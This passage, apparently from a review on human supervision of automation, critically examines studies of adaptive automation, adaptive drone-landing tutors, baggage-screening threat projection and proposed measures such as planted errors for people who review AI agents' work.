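Di Flumeri and colleagues tested their EEG system on 14 professional Italian controllers, apparently in the same simulations of Munich airport that Sebastiani and colleagues used. Each controller worked for 45 minutes with automation fixed at its highest level and for 45 minutes with the adaptive system. When the adaptive system detected low vigilance, it gave controllers a larger area to manage and more manual tasks. It also prompted them with questions about the traffic and highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for some time.

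Controllers' vigilance scores averaged 0.51 with the adaptive system and 0.42 without it. They spent 39 percent of the time in the low-vigilance state with the system, compared with 60 percent without it. Vigilance fell by about 21 percent with the system and 50 percent without it from the first five minutes to the last.

The main weakness is that the researchers judged the system's success by the same score that triggers it. To train the program to recognise low vigilance, they had each controller monitor highly automated traffic for 15 minutes, then labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They also asked two questions during the first five minutes to keep the controller alert. The program may therefore have learned to recognise a person who is answering questions or has just started work. Giving controllers manual tasks changes their brain activity, so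 it could raise the score without making them better at noticing conflicts between aircraft.

Other measurements give only limited support. Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system (p = 0.045), but the highlighting may have contributed. Their ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly. The paper's summary says that performance measures confirmed the results, but according to its discussion section, the researchers could not measure performance because the automation usually left the controllers nothing to do. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns, and members of the team had patented the method of calculating the score.

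The experiment also had no condition in which the automation changed at random times, so the improvement could have come simply from breaking up 45 minutes of monotony. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that random changes would have reduced the decline too, though they expect a smaller benefit.

In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) tested a system that made the task easier when physiological signals indicated high workload. People performed better with this help than with help given at random times. This is evidence that the timing of help matters, but the system treated overload, so the result doesn't show that an EEG trigger can keep a bored supervisor alert.

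### Army aviators and the moment of handover

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory studied how a system should hand work over. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 qualified aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: keeping a circle on a target, managing fuel, responding to warning lights and answering radio calls.

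Vogl and colleagues used a model of task load to trigger the automation because they considered live physiological monitoring too noisy and too dependent on the individual. They had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, so the computer always had a score for the expected load. It automated a task when the score rose above an upper limit and returned one to the operator when the score fell below a lower limit.

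Each aviator completed a ten-minute session under each of four conditions, which combined forced or voluntary handoffs with a transparent or opaque display. The computer switched the automation on or off itself in forced handoffs and only suggested a change in voluntary ones. The transparent display showed the estimated workload and the limits, which the opaque display hid. The simulation paused from time to time for questions about what was happening (to test comprehension) and what would happen next (to test projection).

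| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Aviators understood the situation better when they could accept or refuse a handoff. The questions used to test them may explain part of this advantage, because one was about which tasks the computer had recently automated, and people who had made those decisions themselves would find it easier to answer. Still, the advantage was large and appeared with both displays.

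The laboratory's report concludes that transparent displays increased workload and made multitasking and projection worse, and it recommends hiding the system's reasoning by default. But its own averages show higher multitasking and projection scores with the transparent display, and almost no difference in workload ratings. Only comprehension was better with the opaque display, mainly when handoffs were forced. The contradiction may have arisen because the researchers combined the measures into composite scores using a statistical method in which the sign of a score is arbitrary, so an analyst can find a real difference but misread its direction.

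Vogl and colleagues also infer that aviators trusted the automation more with voluntary handoffs, because the aviators spent less time looking at tasks the computer was doing. Complacency could also explain this. The automation performed most tasks at a level of only about 80 percent, so looking at it less was not obviously an improvement. Aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

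All four conditions used adaptive automation, so the trial cannot show whether it is better than fixed automation. The trial's best-supported lesson is that the system should ask the operator before a handover if there is time. An overloaded operator may not notice the request, and in an emergency the system may have to act without consent.

### Fitting the estimate to the person

Automation triggered by a physiological measure needs a threshold, and the same threshold rarely suits everyone. For example, one supervisor's pupils might be 4 percent wider than at rest during easy work and 9 percent wider during hard work, while another's might be 12 and 17 percent wider. With a threshold of 10 percent, the system would classify the first supervisor as never overloaded and the second as always overloaded, even though both supervisors' pupils widen by the same 5 percentage points between easy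 and hard work.

In the Army data, two physiological measures varied more between aviators than between conditions. Average pupil widening ranged from about 5 to 10 percent across the four conditions, but the standard deviation between aviators within a condition was 8 to 10 percentage points. A measure of heart-rate variability differed by about 11 points between conditions, with standard deviations of 44 to 53. Subtracting each aviator's resting baseline had not removed these individual differences.

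The usual remedy is to calibrate the system to each operator. The air traffic control system had a separate threshold for each controller and adjusted its EEG frequencies to suit that person's brain rhythms. Wilson and Russell found that help improved performance more when they set the trigger for each individual than when they used a group average. However, calibration takes time, and a person's signals can change from one day to the next. Aich and colleagues' review also suggests that results from a calibrated system are weak evidence of how it would work for someone new.

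Engineers can instead try to remove individual differences from the measurements so that one model works for everyone. This can also remove real differences in risk. If a model scores each supervisor relative to their own average, someone who arrives exhausted every day will look normal.

Some jobs may have no usable signal to calibrate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers, neither eye movements nor smartwatch data reliably distinguished success from failure.

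### The 2025 meta-analysis

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with static automation or manual work. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Positive values favour adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95 percent interval |
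|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety, such as handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider |

A *g* of 0.35 would mean that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64 percent of people without it. That would be a useful gain, but there are several reasons to doubt the figure.

The meta-analysis pools comparisons of adaptive automation with manual work and with static automation. In the uninhabited-vehicle trial, the share of map changes that participants noticed was 35 percentage points higher with adaptive automation than with no help, but only 15 points higher than with static automation. A designer who has already decided to automate a task needs the comparison with static automation, and the pooled average may make adaptive automation look more valuable than it is.

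Johnson planned to report how much the effects varied between studies, but the results section gives no figures for this variation. Without them, readers cannot tell how many systems do harm, because the average effect can be positive even when some systems make performance worse. If true effects had an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.4, about one system in five would make performance worse. The results section also has no table of the included studies, so readers cannot check the calculations. Each of the three published intervals extends exactly 0.25 on either side of its average, which is odd because different sets of studies presumably measured the three outcomes.

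According to Johnson, triggers based on the person's state produced the largest benefits and triggers based on performance the smallest and least consistent, but the paper gives no separate figures for the two types. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that the paper describes, people sometimes felt more anxious, more tired and under a heavier workload with performance triggers than with event triggers or manual selection. It makes sense that people dislike a machine that takes over whenever they slip, but these findings are not enough evidence for choosing an EEG trigger over a simpler one.

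### Sending cases to a rested reviewer

Some supervision consists of separate cases, such as medical scans or the proposed actions of a software agent. If either a person or an AI can judge a case, a program can adapt by assigning it to one or the other. Machine-learning researchers call this assignment "learning to defer". A basic version assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same all day. A fatigue-aware version models accuracy as rising over the first few cases, as the person warms up, and later falling as they tire.

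Let *h*(*n*) be the probability that the reviewer judges the next case correctly after reviewing *n* cases, and let *a* be the AI's probability of judging it correctly. The simplest rule sends the case to the reviewer when

$$h(n) > a$$

This rule doesn't account for how each case tires the reviewer, so a small gain on one case may lead to larger losses on later ones. A workload constraint, such as a maximum of 30 cases per shift, makes the program reserve the reviewer for the cases where their review helps most.

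In a hypothetical shift of 60 difficult cases, the AI judges 75 percent correctly. The reviewer judges 90 percent correctly for the first 30 cases and 65 percent after that, assuming for simplicity that they need no warm-up. The reviewer's average is 77.5 percent, so a program that ignores fatigue sends them every case, and the expected number of errors is 13.5. If the program accounts for the decline, it sends the first 30 cases to the reviewer and the rest to the AI, which lowers the expected number of errors to 10.5.

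The benefit depends on the program using the right fatigue curve for the reviewer. If this reviewer never tired, sending them everything would produce only 6 errors, while the fatigue-aware program would produce 10.5. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that one person's performance over a session rarely follows the smooth decline seen in groups. For the same reason, a test with simulated fatigue proves little about real reviewers. If researchers generate the mistakes from the same curve they used to build the program, they show only that the program can exploit a pattern built into it.

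A program could instead track changes in each expert reviewer's accuracy, but it would need to mix in test cases with known answers. Suppose it raises an alarm when a reviewer gets at least five of the last 20 test cases wrong. A reviewer who is still 90 percent accurate would set off the alarm in about 4 percent of sets of 20, and one whose accuracy had fallen to 75 percent would fail to set it off in about 41 percent. If one case in 20 is a test, collecting 20 results takes 400 cases, and a tired reviewer's shift may end before then. The method is therefore better at detecting slow changes, such as loss of skill over months, than fatigue within a shift.

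Sending late cases to the AI also means nobody reviews them. If human review is meant to catch the AI's errors, it would be safer to send those cases to a second, rested person.

### Errors and side effects

False triggers are likely even with a fairly accurate monitor, because operators are usually in an acceptable state. Sebastiani and colleagues' classifier was right up to 84 percent of the time. Suppose a monitor checks an operator every five minutes and correctly identifies both low and normal vigilance 84 percent of the time. If the operator's vigilance is low a tenth of the time, the monitor would raise about one correct alarm and 1.7 false alarms an hour.

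Some designers require two signs before the automation changes, such as high workload and a drop in performance. If two signs were each 84 percent accurate and their errors were unrelated, false alarms would fall to about 0.3 an hour. But the system would fail to detect low vigilance at 29 percent of the checks where it was present, up from 16 percent.

Delay limits what these systems can prevent. The air traffic control system judged vigilance over five-minute periods, so if a controller's vigilance dropped suddenly and stayed low, the system would take between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes to respond. That may be soon enough for a gradual decline during a quiet shift, but it would be too late for a driver who has seven seconds to avoid a barrier. A shorter measuring period would reduce the delay but make each estimate noisier.

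An adaptive system can also oscillate, because its help lowers the workload that triggered it. Suppose a supervisor's workload is 70 without help and 40 with it, and the system helps whenever workload is above 55. It will switch on, switch off when workload falls to 40, and switch on again when workload returns to 70. The standard solution is to set separate limits for switching on and off, as the Army system did. The lower limit has to be below the supervisor's workload while the help is on. Here, a limit of 45 would still cause oscillation, but a limit of 30 would keep the help on until the job became easier. The uninhabited-vehicle system avoided the problem by never switching its help off during a mission, so that trial provides no evidence on oscillation.

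A change in automation that surprises the supervisor can do more harm than the problem it was meant to correct. On Air France 447, the autopilot suddenly handed control to pilots who could not make sense of the situation. The Army results suggest that people keep a better understanding of the situation when they approve each change. However, frequent requests for approval could lead supervisors to click through them reflexively, as Anthropic describes among users of coding agents.

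The privacy risk depends on the trigger. An event trigger or a model of task load needs no information about the supervisor's body, while EEG and heart data could reveal health problems or give an employer grounds to discipline someone for being tired. Supervisors who fear this may try to defeat the monitor. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text says that fatigue is not an emotion, so the ban does not cover fatigue monitoring. Companies could reduce the privacy risk by processing signals on the device, deleting them at the end of the shift and keeping them from managers, but these measures would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the system works.

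Adaptive automation that takes over whenever the work gets hard could further reduce supervisors' practice, leaving them only the easy parts, although Bainbridge argues that they will be needed for the difficult ones. A system that hands work back during quiet periods gives them more practice, but mostly at routine tasks. None of the 35 studies in the meta-analysis measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance after a period of automation. One found no significant difference between adaptive and static support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support.

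## Trials of feedback and training that adapt to the learner

Adaptive feedback and training are meant to improve the supervisor's performance, whereas adaptive automation compensates when that performance is impaired. The longest series of trials comes from Purdue University, where researchers have taught people to land a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The learner uses a throttle and a joystick to land the drone on a pad, slowly and nearly level. On some landings, a program assists by adding its own commands to the learner's.

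### Help that depends on performance and confidence

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Assisting Novices to Emulate Experts*, Byeon, Jin and colleagues used an expert's drone landings to estimate how much importance the expert gave to speed, position and tilt. For each of five novices, a program then adjusted how strongly it steadied the drone, so that the novice's flights came closer to the expert's priorities. Five other novices flew without help. Over 30 landings, the share of safe landings rose clearly in the assisted group and changed little in the other. But the program was still helping in the last ten landings, so the experiment cannot show whether the assisted novices had learned to manage without it, as someone taking over from failed automation must.

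Yuh, Byeon and colleagues (2022), in *A Heuristic Strategy for Cognitive State-based Feedback Control to Accelerate Human Learning*, had 40 people fly the first two and last five of 20 landings unaided. After each landing, participants saw a score out of 1,000, based on time, position, speed and tilt, and rated their self-confidence from 0 to 100. For half of them, a benchmark rule gave help on the next two landings after a low score and withheld it after a high one. The other half had a rule that also took account of their confidence and of any large change in score:

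| Latest score | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower than the last | Help | Help |
| Similar to the last, and low | Help | One landing alone, then help |
| Similar to the last, and high | No help | No help |
| Much higher than the last | No help | No help |

Under the new rule, a learner with steadily low scores and high confidence counts as overconfident. That learner flies once alone and then twice with help, and should notice the difference.

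Participants with the confidence rule averaged 732 points over the session, and those with the benchmark rule averaged 634, with assisted landings included. The gap is modest, at about 0.37 standard deviations of a single landing's score. The published p-value is about 2 in 100 million, but the test treated roughly 760 landings from only 40 people as independent. If half of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people, a test that accounted for those differences would give a p-value of about 0.1.

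The last five landings are a better test of learning. Yuh and colleagues compared only participants who had reached the pad in at least three of them, which left 15 people in the confidence group and 12 in the benchmark group. The confidence group tended to score higher and more consistently. Excluding the people who crashed most often undermines the random assignment, but here it may have favoured the benchmark group, which lost more of its weak performers.

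Even if the new rule worked better, confidence may not be the reason. Confidence changes whether the next landing is assisted in only one of the table's four rows. The new rule also responds to changes in score, which the benchmark does not. For example, a learner whose score has jumped but is still low gets help under the benchmark but flies alone under the new rule. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group, with a rule that tracks changes in score but ignores confidence.

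### Sorting landings into stages

A score shows little about how the learner flew. *Classification of Human Learning Stages via Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (Yuh, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses the whole flight path to assign each drone landing to a learning stage. Novices struggle to keep the drone stable. Advanced beginners can stabilise it but fly inefficiently and differently each time. Competent learners vary less but still have to concentrate hard. Proficient learners fly efficient paths that are very similar to one another.

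The researchers represented each stage by a collection of typical paths. They compared paths using a kernel, a function *k* that gives two paths a similarity score. In the standard version of this method, the squared distance between a new path *x* and a stage's example paths *y* is

$$D^2 = k(x,x) - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} + \overline{k(y,y')}$$

where the bars denote averages over the examples. The program looks for the stage with the smallest distance, and also applies a set of rules.

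The last term accounts for how much the paths within a stage vary. Suppose a path has a similarity of 1 to itself and an average similarity of 0.5 to both the advanced-beginner and the proficient examples. If the advanced-beginner paths vary widely, with an average similarity to one another of 0.3, the squared distance to that stage is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. If the proficient paths are much alike, with an average of 0.9, the squared distance is 1 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.9. The program would therefore favour advanced beginner. Yuh and colleagues found their method more accurate than standard ones, such as choosing the stage with the nearest average path.

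Consistency matters because a good average can hide failures. In the scoring system Purdue used in 2026, a score of about 750 or higher means a safe landing. A learner who scores 800 every time always lands safely, while one who alternates between 1,000 and 600 has the same average but lands safely only half the time. If automation failed and the second learner had to take over, the landing might not be safe.

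Some variation is harmless, however. Byeon, Choi and colleagues noticed in *Stochastic-Skill-Level-Based Shared Control for Human Training in Urban Air Mobility Scenario* that experts flew precisely near obstacles and waypoints but varied more in open air. They designed a system that compares a novice with the range of experts' flights, so a wide turn in open air doesn't count as a lack of skill.

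### Adaptive help compared with plain practice

The 2022 trial compared two ways of giving help and had no group that practised without it. Yuh and Jain included such a group in *Online Self-Confidence Calibration for Improving Learning Outcomes via Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, comparing 12 people who had adaptive help with 12 who flew all 25 landings alone. In the last five landings, average scores were almost identical, at 867 with adaptive help and 864 without, and average confidence was about the same. The adaptive group made slightly fewer safe landings (3.5 out of five, against 3.9), but the difference was not significant.

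Participants with adaptive help reported less mental workload in those five landings, 37 out of 100 compared with 45. The test again counted landings rather than people, and its p-value of 0.042 would probably not remain significant after a correction. Over the whole session, the classifier placed 10.7 of the adaptive group's landings in the top two stages, compared with 4.7 for the group that practised alone. Yuh and Jain attribute this to the program's commands, which made the flight paths look more expert. A certificate based on assisted landings would therefore overstate what a learner can do alone.

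### A tutor that changes its priorities

In 2026, Yuh and Jain tested a tutoring program that also adapts its priorities to each learner. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the learner, the actions available to the tutor and the probability that each action leads to each new state. Each state combines a level of confidence, a level of workload and a learning stage. Confidence and workload can each be low, medium or high, and learning stage has three levels because the model merges the top two stages, so there are 27 possible states.

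Before each landing, the tutor chooses whether to switch assistance on and whether the feedback on the previous landing should be negative, neutral or positive in tone. A language model then writes the feedback. In the fitted model, a learner with low confidence who gets positive feedback has about a 30 percent chance of moving to medium or high confidence when flying without assistance, compared with 22 percent when flying with it.

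The program chooses actions by their long-term value. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *T* is the probability of each next state *s′*, the value of the best plan that starts with this action is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *γ* determines how much later rewards count. The reward combines three objectives:

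$$R = \alpha_1 R_1 + \alpha_2 R_2 + \alpha_3 R_3$$

The first objective is to match the learner's confidence to their stage of learning. An overconfident novice, for example, should fly alone and receive negative feedback. The second is to keep the workload suitable for that stage. Yuh and Jain base this aim on the Yerkes-Dodson curve, which has weak foundations. The third is to move the learner towards proficiency.

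The third objective gives the full reward of 1.0 both when a novice flies with help and when a proficient learner flies alone, but at most 0.55 for an advanced beginner. If this were the only objective, the tutor would have no incentive to help a novice progress, because assisting on every landing would already earn the maximum.

### One weight update

The weights *α* start equal and change after every ten landings. The program first measures how far the learner is from each objective, using averages over those ten landings and converting scores to a scale of 0 to 100:

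$$V_1 = (\text{confidence} - \text{score})^2$$

$$V_2 = (\text{workload} - (100 - \text{score}))^2$$

$$V_3 = \max(0,\ 85 - \text{score})^2 + \lambda\sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the learner's scores, so the third measure penalises inconsistency as well as low scores. Yuh and Jain don't report *λ*, the size of the penalty for inconsistency, so readers cannot tell how much consistency counted.

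Suppose a learner has an average score of 80, confidence of 78 and workload of 23. Confidence is 2 points below the score, workload is 3 points above its target of 20, and the score is 5 points short of 85. Leaving out the penalty for inconsistency, the three measures are 4, 9 and 25. The program converts them into target weights:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{e^{0.25V_i}}{e^{0.25V_1} + e^{0.25V_2} + e^{0.25V_3}}$$

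All three objectives were nearly met, yet learning stage, which was 5 points off its target, gets 97.7 percent of the weight. Workload gets 1.8 percent and confidence 0.5 percent.

The program then moves the actual weights towards these targets in small steps, with a weak pull towards a set of prior weights. If it started from equal weights, used equal prior weights and continued until the weights stopped changing, they would still end at about 0.5, 1.9 and 97.6 percent. The number and size of the steps are also unreported, so the weights may not have moved this far. Some learners' weights were evidently less extreme, since one analysis found a group whose weights for confidence and workload were roughly equal.

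### What the 40 learners did

Forty people aged 18 to 70 each made two landings alone, then 30 in training, then a final five alone. They flew three of every ten training landings without help. Yuh and Jain grouped the participants by the objective with the most weight. The table gives averages from the final five landings, with the standard deviation between people's scores in brackets.

| Main priority | People | Score out of 1,000 | Confidence | Workload |
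|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence throughout | 9 | 793 (108) | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Workload throughout | 8 | 934 (35) | 88.5 | 45.8 |
| Learning stage throughout | 7 | 652 (235) | 55.3 | 53.1 |
| Changed during training | 16 | 814 (171) | 69.6 | 54.8 |

Final scores differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.013), and group membership accounted for about a quarter of their variation. Improvement over the first two landings did not differ significantly (p = 0.42). The groups may therefore have differed in skill from the start, although a real difference in improvement could also have gone undetected in groups this small.

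The weights depend on the scores, so a difference in final scores is not evidence that one set of priorities taught people better. If a learner averages 93 out of 100, the third measure, learning stage, is zero apart from any penalty for inconsistency. The second, workload, is zero only if the learner reports a workload of 7, so a learner with that average who still finds the task moderately demanding will have workload as the main priority. People with low scores will tend to have learning stage as their main priority. The seven people in that group might also have done badly partly because the third reward favoured helping novices, which would have given them less practice alone. These explanations cannot be separated in this study.

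Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people whose priorities changed did better than they would have with a fixed policy, because no comparison group had one. They still take the lack of significant differences between most groups as a sign that everyone benefited, but the results would look the same if the adaptation had helped nobody and everyone had simply improved with practice. They also report that people whose priorities changed generally did better than the others, except for the workload group. But the 16 people whose priorities changed averaged 814 points, only slightly more than the other 24, who averaged 799.

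The study shows that the program can run during a training session and assign different priorities to different people. A trial to test whether this helps would randomly assign learners to changing weights, fixed weights or practice alone.

### Guidance for pilots in a virtual cockpit

Feedback can also adapt while a person is working. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system that guides pilots through checks before take-off, and tested it in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter cockpit. Sensors on the forehead measured changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and a program used these signals to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

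A language model used these classifications to choose the form and amount of guidance. An overloaded pilot mainly saw a ghostly hand pointing to the next control. An underloaded pilot also got more detailed spoken or written instructions, meant to keep the pilot engaged.

Eight licensed pilots worked through nine procedures under each of three conditions: a paper checklist, guidance in a random form and adaptive guidance. All three included error alerts. The classifier rated working memory as optimal more often with adaptive guidance than in the other conditions. Attention did not differ, and perception was best with random guidance. Wen and colleagues found that the language model confused attention with perception, so its choices often had a poor basis.

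Pilots made about 55 percent more errors with adaptive guidance than with the paper checklist (p = 0.023), and about as many as with random guidance. According to the paper's summary, adaptive guidance reduced completion times, but the differences were not significant. Wen and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have become complacent and followed the tips without concentrating. The result is tentative because only eight pilots took part, but it shows why trials need to count errors even when brain-state scores improve.

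The comparison between novices and experts rests on interviews with these eight pilots and five others. The two who had flown real Black Hawks said experienced crews wouldn't need the system for routine operations, but it could help trainees learn where the controls are. Both wanted only critical information in demanding phases of flight. One less experienced pilot thought the random version, which gave more background, would suit a complete beginner. Another said the adaptive version showed the next step but not where an earlier mistake had occurred. These opinions are useful for design, but the study did not measure whether guidance affects novices and experts differently.

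### Artificial threats in baggage screening

Airport security uses a form of feedback designed for people who monitor, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If screeners report it, the software tells them that the threat was artificial. If they clear the bag, it tells them that they missed a threat. This gives screeners regular feedback on their detection, which real threats are far too rare to provide.

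Laboratory research supports the idea of making targets less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses in the stretches that followed, which had rare targets and no feedback. The bursts seem to have worked by lowering the response threshold.

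Lowering the supervisor's threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. In the earlier illustration, a machine fails once in 1,000 actions, the supervisor has a sensitivity of 2, and a miss is 140 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then about 2, and the supervisor misses about half of the failures. Planting six artificial failures per 1,000 actions would lower the threshold to about 1 if the supervisor treated them as real. The miss rate would fall to 16 percent, but the false alarm rate would rise from about 2 to 16 percent. The supervisor would raise about 400 extra false alarms for each extra real failure caught, which is too many when a miss is only 140 times as bad. Planting failures would be worthwhile if misses were bad enough to justify that many false alarms, or if it also made the supervisor look more carefully.

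Practice can improve sensitivity too, but the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar threats. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) had people search X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. They got better at recognising the knives but not at scanning the bags, and their performance dropped when the researchers introduced new knives. A screener could become good at finding the artificial threats in the software's library without improving as much at finding real ones.

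Airports can easily count the artificial threats their screeners catch, but not the real ones they miss. Covert tests, in which inspectors carry imitation weapons through a checkpoint, are a more independent measure. Individual results are also noisy. A screener who catches 80 percent of artificial threats in the long run could score from about 69 to 91 percent on a set of 50.

### Planted errors, rotation and practice for people who supervise AI agents

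Proposals for supervising AI agents include planting errors for supervisors to find, rotating supervisors between tasks and having them practise without AI. Each has some support from evidence in other kinds of work, but none has been shown to reduce the share of errors that people miss when they supervise agents in their jobs.

| Measure | Tested elsewhere | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors with feedback | Visual search experiments | One coding experiment, without a comparison group |
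| Rotation between tasks | Monitoring experiments with breaks or spells of manual work | Proposed only |
| Regular practice without AI | Monitoring experiments with spells of manual work, but not for keeping skills over months | Proposed only |

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after learning how they had done in the first round. Anthropic also planted a dangerous command in its testers' sessions, but to measure how many would refuse it rather than to train them.

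Planted errors are harder to make safe in an agent's work than in an X-ray image, where the artificial gun exists only on the screen. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software has to remove the defect before anyone uses the code, or block the command before it runs. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot deleted folders and exposed passwords may still miss code that ignores refunds.

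Rotation gives people a break from monitoring, and breaks improved detection in experiments by Mackworth and by Parasuraman and colleagues. EU aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. Frequent rotation might disrupt work more in software than in baggage screening, because a programmer who returns to an agent's half-finished change has to work out what the agent has done in the meantime, whereas a screener can judge each bag on its own.

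Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this might take a lot of practice. After they began using AI, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that drop, an hour of unaided work each week would probably not prevent a similar one unless it included feedback on what the person had missed.

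### From flying to supervising

Participants in the Purdue studies learn to fly, but a supervisor also has to keep watching while nothing happens, notice that the automation is failing and decide whether to intervene. Learning to land well might help someone recognise a bad approach, and it should help after a takeover. It doesn't obviously help them stay attentive to a machine that nearly always lands safely, since experts become complacent too.

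Researchers could test this directly by training people with adaptive help, fixed help or practice alone, and then asking them all to supervise an automatic landing system that occasionally fails. They would measure the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of safe landings after a takeover. If each person faced only one failure, detecting a reduction in the miss rate from 40 to 30 percent would take about 350 people per group. Giving each person more failures would reduce that number but make the failures less surprising.

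Help during training can also create dependence. Byeon and colleagues cite research in which constantly assisting people through forces on the controls slowed their learning, perhaps because they adapted to the assisted task instead of the real one. One of the pilots whom Wen and colleagues interviewed worried that people used to the guidance might panic if it failed. Frequent feedback may also create dependence. In a 1984 review, *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued that feedback after every attempt can improve performance during practice but make people rely on it. Later studies have given mixed results. Purdue's learners received a score after every training landing and took the final tests soon after training. A test some weeks later, without help or scores, would better measure what they had retained.

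Another weak point is that the 2026 tutor relies on self-reports for two of its three objectives, and few people can rate their own workload as precisely as its formula requires. Suppose a learner's confidence is 20 points off its target, workload is 21 points off, and the third objective is already met. The formula would give workload more than 99.99 percent of the target weight. If the learner had rated workload two points closer to its target, almost all the weight would go to confidence instead.

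The target for confidence is also questionable, because the program compared participants' confidence that they would land safely with their score. A learner who scores 800 out of 1,000 every time lands safely every time and could reasonably be 100 percent confident, but the program would treat this as 20 points of overconfidence.

Learners may also change their answers once they discover how those answers affect the training. A novice who prefers flying with help could report low confidence to get more of it, much as Tesla drivers learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders. Tutors could rely less on self-reports by asking people to predict each result before seeing it. If a learner gives a 90 percent chance of a safe landing on each of 20 attempts and lands safely on 12, the learner is clearly overconfident, and the tutor need not assume how a score should relate to a feeling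 of confidence. A supervisor could similarly predict whether an agent's code contains a defect, but checking the prediction would require cases with known answers.
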